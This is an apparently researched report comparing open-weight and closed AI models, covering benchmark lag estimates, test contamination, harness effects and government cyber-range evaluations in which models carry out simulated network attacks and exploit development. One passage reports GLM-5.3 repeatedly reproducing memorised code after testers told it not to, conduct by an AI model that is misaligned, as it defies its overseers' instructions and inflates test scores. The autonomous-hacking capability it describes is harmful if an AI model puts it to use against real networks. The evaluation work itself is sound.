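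The defence is weaker for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, a set of expert-level science problems. GPT-5.5 led by only 7 and 5 points respectively, although both benchmarks left room for a larger gap. Memorised fixes and faulty graders may be hiding a larger difference on SWE-bench Verified. There is no equally obvious explanation for the small gap on FrontierScience, so that result is evidence against a lag as long as 8 months in science.

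CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 suggests that the choice of tests matters. CAISI used 15 benchmarks, none of them for abstract reasoning, and found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro score within about 2 points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that CAISI lists for both. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, which is four months older than GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 did better at hacking (39% against 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond), which may explain some of the gap. Dropping ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests relative to GPT-5.5, probably explains some of the rest.

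### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar formula, but for whole benchmarks rather than single tasks. It places around 40 of them on one scale, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. The scale has two fixed points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

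The slope matters because an extra point of capability raises scores on some benchmarks much more than on others. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, so a model with a capability of 145.4 should score 50% on each. In early 2026, the best closed models were on average 8 points above the best open-weight ones. A model 8 points higher should score 84% on ARC-AGI but only 65% on WeirdML.

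Epoch estimates the slopes from the scores and also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so a steep, consistent benchmark has more influence than a shallow, erratic one. This avoids CAISI's somewhat arbitrary decision to weight five domains equally. But the formula doesn't balance the domains, so a domain with many benchmarks could dominate the index.

To estimate the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

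To test whether one model was "significantly better" than another, Epoch recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is lenient, and Epoch says the lag would grow to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate had to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

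The choice of rule can change the date, as it does for Kimi K2.6. The model scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released in November 2025. It had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the strict rule, but it could have under the lenient rule, because its plausible scores ranged from 148.4 to 159.3.

Having few test results can shorten an open-weight model's estimated lag, because the range of plausible scores is wide and it is easier to count the model as level with a better one. Epoch's data for May also list V4 Pro without an index score, so Epoch's 4-month figure excludes that model, which CAISI put 8 months behind.

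Epoch AI had estimated a lag of 3.5 months in October 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The rise to 4 months is well within that interval, so it is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind.

### Timing when a model reaches a given score

A researcher can also measure the lag without fitting abilities to a new set of results, by picking a score on an existing index and comparing the date when a closed model first reached it with the date when an open-weight model did. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

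Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3, Raschka put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight release. Counting from October 23, when Moonshot first sold access to K3.1 Pro, would give a lag of 52 days.

Raschka looks back from an open-weight model to when a closed model first matched it. A researcher can also look forward from a closed model and measure how long an open-weight model takes to catch up. For Fable 5.1, that took 64 days, and the figure won't change. But looking back from today's best open-weight model gives a number that grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out.

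A government that wants to know when everyone will have the abilities of today's best closed model needs the forward-looking figure, which isn't available yet for the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on December 3 with a score of 368, and no open-weight model had come close to that score. An average of completed waits leaves out models that no open-weight model has matched yet, so it can make open-weight developers seem to catch up faster than they do.

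In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and timed how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each one. They chose about four benchmarks to suit each era, because old tests become too easy to separate new models. R1-0528 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

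Three eras are a small sample for a trend, and the result depends on which closed model is used to mark the start of the era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Measured from that model, the catch-up time fell by less than a third from the previous era.

The choice of tests had an even larger effect on the figure for o1-preview. Raschka put the original DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release on January 20, 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview exactly 130 days earlier, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek took a little over four months to match o1-preview on one set of tests and twice as long on the other.

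### Why the published lags differ

| Estimate | Date | Models compared | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | 16 benchmarks, five domains weighted equally | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, day by day | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 15 benchmarks, none for abstract reasoning | About 6 months |
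| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Four agent benchmarks | 6 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days, or 64 when the weights came out |

Some of the difference between 8 months and 93 days may be real progress, since K3.1 Pro came out half a year after V4 Pro. But these two estimates can't show how much, because they use different methods and different sets of tests. Raschka's own figures allow a better comparison, putting Kimi K3 95 days behind at its release in July and K3.1 Pro 64 days behind in November. Moonshot therefore narrowed the gap on that index, but two releases from one company are too few to show that open-weight models in general are catching up.

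The two estimates from May are harder to reconcile, which may be partly because the organisations start counting from different points. CAISI matches V4 Pro to GPT-5 and counts from the day GPT-5 came out. Epoch counts from the last day on which the best closed model was still no better than the open-weight one. Gemini 3 Pro came out on November 18, 2025, and scored 3.5 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index. If GPT-5 was still level with the frontier until then, Epoch's method would put V4 Pro about 5 months behind, even with CAISI's estimate of its ability. Epoch's daily averaging, however, lengthens its estimate, because the lag grows between open-weight releases.

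The choice of tests matters at least as much. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' agent benchmarks, so by that measure it was not behind, although the researchers still preferred Fable for their daily work. Lambert (*Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, 2026) argues that Chinese developers can keep up wherever they can build or buy training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, but expects them to struggle more in areas such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data are more private and good tests are scarce. If so, an index made mostly of coding and command-line tasks will show a shorter lag than users in those professions would find.

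The two estimates for GLM-5.2 agree. CAISI and Cloutier and colleagues had no benchmarks in common and used different calculations, but both matched the model with GPT-5.2 and put it about six months behind the frontier. A lag of roughly half a year for leading open-weight models in mid-2026 is so far better supported than any of the more extreme figures. It is also close to the 4 to 7 months that AISI found for hacking alone.

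These lags all start from the day a closed model became public, and its developer may have had it for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI. The lag behind the best models inside the leading companies is therefore longer than any figure in the table, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

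## Do the models hold up on tests their developers did not choose?

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 Pro put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran its own set of tests and found V4 Pro closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These findings could both be correct, because the two organisations mostly used different tests.

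### DeepSeek V4 Pro against Claude Opus 4.6

CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are nearly equal on some tests and far apart on others. The table also includes GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper closed model from OpenAI.

| Test | Tasks | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Public | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 32% | 46% | 32% |
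| PortBench | Private | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | No result |

Scores near 100% leave little room for a gap, so comparing odds is fairer. Opus 4.6's odds of success were 1.1 times V4 Pro's on GPQA-Diamond and 1.3 times on SWE-bench Verified, but 1.9 times on PortBench and 2.0 times on ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro did worse relative to Opus 4.6 on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two tests with hidden tasks. The size of the PortBench gap is uncertain because V4 Pro's score has a standard error of 5.4 points.

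Hidden tasks may not be why V4 Pro fell behind, however. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and Opus 4.6's odds there were 1.8 times V4 Pro's. DeepSeek's report includes none of the three tests on which V4 Pro fell well behind. DeepSeek could not have included PortBench, because only CAISI has the tasks.

DeepSeek may have published only its best results, or it may have decided early which tests mattered and trained the model for the skills they measure, which is ordinary product development. V4 Pro may also be weaker at the kinds of work for which DeepSeek didn't report results. CAISI's scores can't show which of these explanations is right.

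An earlier Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, had similar strengths and weaknesses on public tests. In CAISI's November 2025 evaluation, it scored 84% on the mathematics test OTIS-AIME 2025, against 67% for the older Claude Opus 4. On SWE-bench Verified, which requires the model to work as an agent, it scored 56%, against 67% for Opus 4. So an open-weight model can match a closed one at answering questions and still trail it as an agent, even on public tasks.

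### Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.2

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but only on standard coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which is a standard benchmark, CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. That gap is nearly five standard errors, and CAISI gave both models the same token budget. Opus 4.8 may have gained more from memorised fixes than GLM-5.2 did, though CAISI's results don't show whether that happened. GLM-5.2 also scored lower than Opus 4.8 on PortBench (41.7% against 60.7%), but this doesn't refute Z.ai's claim because PortBench isn't a standard benchmark.

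Other coding tests support Z.ai's claims. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, Z.ai reported GLM-5.2 one point behind Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, a set of engineering projects that take hours or even dozens of hours. A month later, Moonshot recalculated the benchmark's published results and found GLM-5.2 ahead, 67.3 to 66.7.

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 34.3% on PostTrainBench, where an agent fine-tunes small language models, slightly above Opus 4.8's 34.1%. GLM-5.2 came second in web development in Arena's vote-based ranking, ahead of every version of Opus 4.

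Yet some of Z.ai's own scores don't fit the claim that GLM-5.2 falls between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Marathon, a test of very long coding jobs, Z.ai reported 13.0 for GLM-5.2, and Moonshot later measured 40.0 for Opus 4.8. On DeepSWE, Z.ai reported 46.2, while the public leaderboard had Opus 4.8 at 59.0. Different harnesses may explain part of these gaps, but probably not the threefold difference on SWE-Marathon. The claim describes GLM-5.2's better coding results and is an unreliable guide for a buyer with an unusual or very long coding job.

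### A comparison of 17 public and private benchmarks

Two models are too few to show a general pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study, used about 110 data points from nine public and eight private benchmarks. It found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

The researchers divided each benchmark into score thresholds, usually 5 points apart. For each threshold, they counted the months from when a closed model first passed it to when an open-weight model first did. If the same two models were paired at several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers included that pair only once.

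Few benchmarks test every important model, so the first model recorded as passing a threshold may not have been the first to do so. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each pairing was plausible and rejected those where a missing model would probably have changed the gap. The researchers then checked its judgements and overruled some, always to accept a pairing it had rejected. The selection depends heavily on discretion, but they published the data, code and reasons, so anyone can redo it.

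They suspect that developers of open-weight models fail to remove all benchmark data from their training sets, train towards the public tests, or both. That would explain the result, but the two groups of benchmarks also differ in who ran the tests. A single independent evaluator ran every model in a comparable way on only three of the nine public benchmarks. Four relied largely on scores submitted by developers or other users. On a fifth, Humanity's Last Exam, all the open-weight scores that counted were self-reported.

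A generous self-reported score makes an open-weight model seem to pass a threshold sooner, which shortens the lag measured on public benchmarks. Some of the difference between 4–6 months and 8–10 months could come from self-reporting, even if no model had trained on any test. The public and private benchmarks also cover different subjects, since all three that the study classes as reasoning tests are private.

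The researchers also warn that the first model to pass a threshold often does so on an unusually good run. If a benchmark tests more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances at such a run, which would lengthen the measured lag of open models.

Recent private results were also scarce. In the discussion below the study, a reader asked what would happen if ARC-AGI-2's organisers tested V4 Pro and got a score near CAISI's 46%. One of the researchers agreed that this would probably add gaps of about 5 months and of 8 to 9 months, and said such scores could affect the results. The 8-to-10-month figure is best treated as a rough estimate that one or two new models could change.

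### Could poor hosting explain the gap?

Testers with private tasks often avoid Chinese developers' servers and instead pay outside hosts that promise not to keep the prompts. Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR do this, as do the study's researchers for WeirdML, a private benchmark they run. A badly configured host would therefore lower open-weight models' scores mainly on private tests.

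Artificial Analysis (2026) compared models' scores on different hosts with a reference score from its own copy of the official weights. On 250 exam questions, GLM-5.2 got half the reference score or less on the hosts with the tightest limits on answer length, because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. On a tool-calling test, gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on some hosts, compared with a reference score of 37%. However, V4 Pro matched the reference on most hosts.

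Poor hosting could therefore have lengthened the study's private lag by an unknown amount. It can't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and first reproduced published scores.

### Had the closed developers seen the private tests?

Some of these benchmarks are only loosely private. To test a closed model on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks, the organisers have to send the tasks to the developer's servers. For open-weight models, they send the tasks to other companies. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The two versions of ARC-AGI and the two parts of FrontierMath make up half of the study's private benchmarks.

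If a closed developer trained on tasks it had received this way, its models would pass thresholds too early and the lag would look longer than it is. No evidence shows that this happened, but the study can't rule it out. PortBench has a smaller risk of the same kind because CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. The prompts would have revealed the programs to translate, but presumably not the hidden test cases used for scoring.

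Models are unlikely to have seen newly written questions in training. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) uses questions from six Japanese financial exams held between May and August 2026, after every training cutoff the developers had reported. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8% without tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 83.4%, and K3 scored 79.9%.

The tax accountants' exam gives the cleanest comparison. It took place on August 4–6, eight weeks after Fable 5's release and nearly three weeks after K3's, so neither model could have been trained on it before launch. Fable 5 scored 79.4% and K3 scored 48.3%.

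A closed model can therefore have a very large lead without having seen the questions. But most errors came from missing knowledge, and a Chinese developer has little commercial reason to teach its model Japanese tax law. The gap may only mean that closed models know more about subjects few developers focus on. When the models could search the web, the best open-weight score rose to 92.9% and the best closed score to 97.3%. This test can't show whether leaked tasks affected scores on ARC-AGI-2 or FrontierMath.

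### Does a plain harness hold open-weight models back?

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of the newsletter Interconnects, Brand and Lambert (2026) object that CAISI and Epoch AI test models in overly simple set-ups. CAISI gives a model a command line, a loop and a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work in richer harnesses such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert point out that someone has already translated Bun, a large programming tool, from one language to another by changing a million lines of code. They argue that tests in plain harnesses would suggest such work was impossible.

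Brand and Lambert want evaluators to use each model's preferred harness and prompts. Brand, who wrote most of the passage recommending this, believes the best open-weight models are close to the closed ones, while Lambert thinks the gap is larger.

The objection is a reasonable criticism of absolute scores. The Bun example is less convincing against PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78% in CAISI's plain harness. A plain harness could explain the gap between open-weight and closed models only if it lowered the open-weight models' scores more.

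*Harness-Bench* (2026) gives the objection some support. It ran Kimi K3 in seven harnesses and got scores from 60.0 to 69.5 on general tasks. On 26 tasks involving images and other media, scores ranged from 28.1 to 72.7. But K3's lowest general score came in Claude Code, one of the richer harnesses that Brand and Lambert recommend. How well a harness suits the model seems to affect scores more than how plain the harness is.

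Direct comparisons of plain and rich harnesses mostly show small differences in accuracy. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran K3 and GLM-5.3 on 642 coding tasks in the plain mini-SWE-agent and two harnesses with more tools. The only statistically significant difference among the six comparisons was 1.7 points, between the two richer harnesses. Sugiura and colleagues report that K3 scored 90.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 91.0% in Moonshot's Kimi Code on the Japanese exams with web access. Liu and Han found that Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were within 2 points of each other on the larger part of SWE-bench Verified, averaged over the models they ran there.

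Closed models can lose at least as much in a common harness. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office work, GPT-5.4's task completion rate was 29 percentage points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in the common harness, and Opus 4.6's was 17 points higher in Claude Code. Adding detailed instructions shrank the differences to 6 points or less.

The harness can still change the size of a lead. On 32 web-design tasks in *RefCraft* (2026), GPT-6 Astra beat K3 by 1.0 point in OpenCode, 1.9 in Claude Code and 9.9 in Codex. Astra won in all three harnesses, but someone who saw only the Codex result would greatly overestimate its usual lead.

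Token budgets give Brand and Lambert a better argument. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the plain harness and half as many in one of the richer harnesses, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three harnesses. A model like K3 could therefore hit a fixed token limit in a plain harness on tasks it would have finished in a better one. CAISI reports PortBench results at only one token budget, so its data can't rule this out for V4 Pro. The problem is unlikely to affect ARC-AGI-2, since CAISI doesn't list it among the tests that used an agent harness.

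### Closed models drop too

GPT-5.4 mini scored within 3 points of V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, so its score dropped about as far as V4 Pro's between SWE-bench Verified and PortBench. It seems more likely that cheaper models catch up first on familiar tests, whether or not their weights are public, than that DeepSeek trained for the tests. If V4 Pro's results were proof of such training, GPT-5.4 mini's results would be reason to suspect OpenAI too.

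The clearest reversal in CAISI's data is between two leading closed models. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on PortBench. That 23-point swing is more than four standard errors. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench, a swing about half as large that noise could much more easily explain. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's score rose from 79% to 87% on SWE-bench Verified but only from 60% to 61% on PortBench.

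Developers' published scores for closed models also tend to fall when outsiders run the tests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, found that self-reported scores for Claude and Gemini models were 2–4% higher than the best results from open-source harnesses. The survey attributes the difference to the developers' prompts, methods of choosing among answers and extra computing, rather than to better models.

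Still, the 17-benchmark study found a longer lag for open-weight models on private tests than on public ones. This suggests that they lose more on private tests, on average, than other models do, since the lag should be about the same on both kinds of test if every model lost the same amount. Self-reporting and poor hosting may account for part of the difference, but the study gives no way to work out how much.

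### Where outside tests agreed with the developer

The Artificial Analysis index supports DeepSeek's claim for V4 Pro. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used that index to match V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and put V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, almost exactly what DeepSeek's own tests implied. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the same index, compared with CAISI's figure of six months.

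Moonshot wrote in its launch post that Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that users will notice the difference. By scaling01's (2026) count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

Artificial Analysis also placed K3 third, behind the same two models. On the firm's version of AutomationBench, K3 came first, as it had in Moonshot's table. It came second on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office tasks, so open-weight models don't always do worse on private tests.

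In at least one row of its table, Moonshot gave a rival a higher score than another source did. It listed Fable 5 at 41.4 on PostTrainBench, while *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists 30.7. Moonshot let Opus 4.8 take over whenever Fable 5 refused a request, which may explain the difference. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi complains that Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort on every test, but Moonshot's table lists the same setting for Fable 5, Sol and Opus 4.8.

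K3's standing varies much more on tests outside that table. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first in Arena's blind votes on web interfaces, ahead of Fable 5, but was far behind in Epoch AI's results on the hardest part of FrontierMath.

| Test | In Moonshot's launch table? | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend | No | 1,679 | 1,631 |
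| AA-Briefcase | Yes | 1,547 | 1,583 |
| JFinBench, without tools | No | 79.9% | 95.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | No | About 39% | Close to 90% |

The first two rows are ratings on a scale like the one used in chess. K3's 48-point lead in Code Arena means voters would prefer its work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time, which is a modest advantage. The FrontierMath gap is much larger. OpenAI's access to the problems probably doesn't explain it, because Anthropic's models also score far above K3.

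scaling01 had noticed that Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included no serious mathematics and no long-document tests, while 24 of them measured vision or agent work. Moonshot later filled some of the gaps in the model card on Hugging Face. It added a long-document test and CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems on which K3 scored 23.4 and Sol 32.3.

K3's estimated lag also depends on the index used. scaling01 estimated about 1.5 months from Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months from a preliminary calculation of the Epoch Capabilities Index. thezvi read the second estimate as about six months. More than half of the weight in Artificial Analysis's index goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. The preliminary Epoch calculation included FrontierMath but also used some of Moonshot's own scores, so a fully independent one might put K3 further behind.

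## What do independent tests show about misuse in cyberattacks and biology?

Outsiders have tested open-weight models for hacking more often than for any other kind of misuse. In December 2026, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro could attack simulated company networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted-access closed model from June. In the best-documented attack on real targets, a person did most of the successful work. Public evidence on biology is much more limited.

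### What do the hacking tests measure?

The simplest tests check one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI used 70 such tasks in its July 2026 study and sorted them by the expertise typically needed to solve them. Eighteen require only a technical background, 25 require one to three years of cybersecurity experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten.

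ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, or exploit. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. It can earn up to 16 flags per flaw, for steps ranging from early ones such as reproducing a crash to the most serious, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The score is the percentage of flags captured, so a model can score 20% or 30% without building an attack that takes over a machine.

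Cyber ranges test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack. One such range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The agent starts with access to the network and must work through the steps in order, so failing one step may end the attack even if the agent could have done all the later ones.

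A model that does well only on skill tasks could still help a hacker who plans the attack and handles the difficult parts. A cyber range shows how far the model gets on its own.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four difficulty levels of the skill tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In its internal tests, AISI had found that open-weight models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind.

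Both models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 Pro and was not among the best hacking models even at release. V4 Pro's lag on this range was therefore more than seven months, although AISI's headline figure for the two models is 4 to 7 months.

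AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. A stall is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long task.

CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, even though it had found the model's overall ability comparable to that of the older GPT-5.2. Newer closed models still scored much higher. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

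The open-weight models were cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. That would help only if V4 Pro sometimes got past the step where it usually gets stuck by luck, and AISI reported no complete attack by the model.

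### Kimi K3 completes an attack

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the model. In The Last Ones, a multi-step cyberattack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two strongest closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

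The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has directed it to a target and given it initial access. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range, in April. K3, an open-weight model, completed it about three months later, though much less reliably.

K3 did worse at building exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and never achieved arbitrary code execution in 41 tasks, while the best US models averaged 20 successes. That gap is far too large to be luck, but it doesn't rule out K3 having some ability, since a model with a 7% chance of success on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

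CAISI reported an ExploitBench score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2, then listed it as 24% in the K3 assessment two weeks later without explaining the change. If the second score is about as precise as the first, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. CAISI had rewritten ExploitBench to run in the open-source framework Inspect, and it may have changed the set-up between the two reports.

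The scores of the closed models also rose. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the top US models in the K3 assessment, while the highest score in CAISI's earlier report was 57.2%. The US models are unnamed, so readers can't tell whether CAISI tested newer models or changed the test. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is therefore best measured within the K3 assessment alone, where it is 8 points. Comparing scores across the two reports would inflate it to almost 11 points.

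### GLM-5.3, a model trained for security work

Z.ai had published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the successor, GLM-5.3, on hacking tasks and then advertised the results. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

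Irregular, a security research firm, later tested GLM-5.3 and found that it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A benchmark of known vulnerabilities, such as CyberGym, may reward this kind of recall, so its scores should be read with care. Irregular did not show that GLM-5.3 did this on CyberGym.

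In Irregular's simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. The gap was much smaller in Anthropic's tests of exploit development, where GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Anthropic sells competing models and may benefit if governments see open-weight rivals as dangerous, but Irregular also found GLM-5.3 capable. The two results are compatible if GLM-5.3 is good at single exploits but weaker at connecting many steps into an attack.

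The most practical result is Epoch AI's October report that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update, so the exploits would have worked against a browser that people were using at the time. ExploitBench also gives the model a patch to start from, but it tests old flaws in a laboratory copy of the software.

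### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

By autumn, The Last Ones had become too easy to distinguish between the best models, so AISI built harder ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, gives results for three of them. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) describes the set-up in more detail. Both models used the same harness and the same standard hacking tools, without internet access. Each attempt had a budget of 200 million tokens, twice the July limit.

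| Range | Conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside the network; antivirus on every machine | 3 of 10 complete, step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 complete, step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside, with one vulnerable website as the way in; machines patched | 1 of 10 complete | None complete; best run reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | No planted route and no known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

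The difference between three successes and two is too small to show that either model is better. Even if both models had a 25% chance of completing each attack, they would finish with different totals about 80% of the time. Faisal reports AISI's warning that 10 to 12 attempts can't rule out modest differences in either direction. The evidence supports only the claim that the two models are roughly equal on these ranges.

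*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost about the same, one success would cost an average of about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Failures may cost more, since a stuck agent can keep going until its budget runs out. Even so, these are small sums for a criminal group.

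Martin also notes that the US government ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. By November, anyone in the world could download a model with similar results on these ranges.

By then, the best closed models had advanced further. *AISI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published a week earlier, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the hardest range in every completed run. They also found routes into the network that its designers hadn't planted. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time, which shows how quickly results on a range can change. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

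All these ranges lack features that real attackers face. Nobody watches the network or responds to the intrusion, and the agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. A real security team might stop an attack at step 3 that would have reached step 20 in the simulation. Both versions of Doing Life contain a deliberately built route to the goal, and neither includes cloud services, which many companies depend on. The antivirus software in Doing Life makes it more realistic than The Last Ones, but AISI cautions that success on either version of Doing Life doesn't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

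### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Skill tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Skill tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
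| CAISI, reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Not specified | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | About 4½ months |

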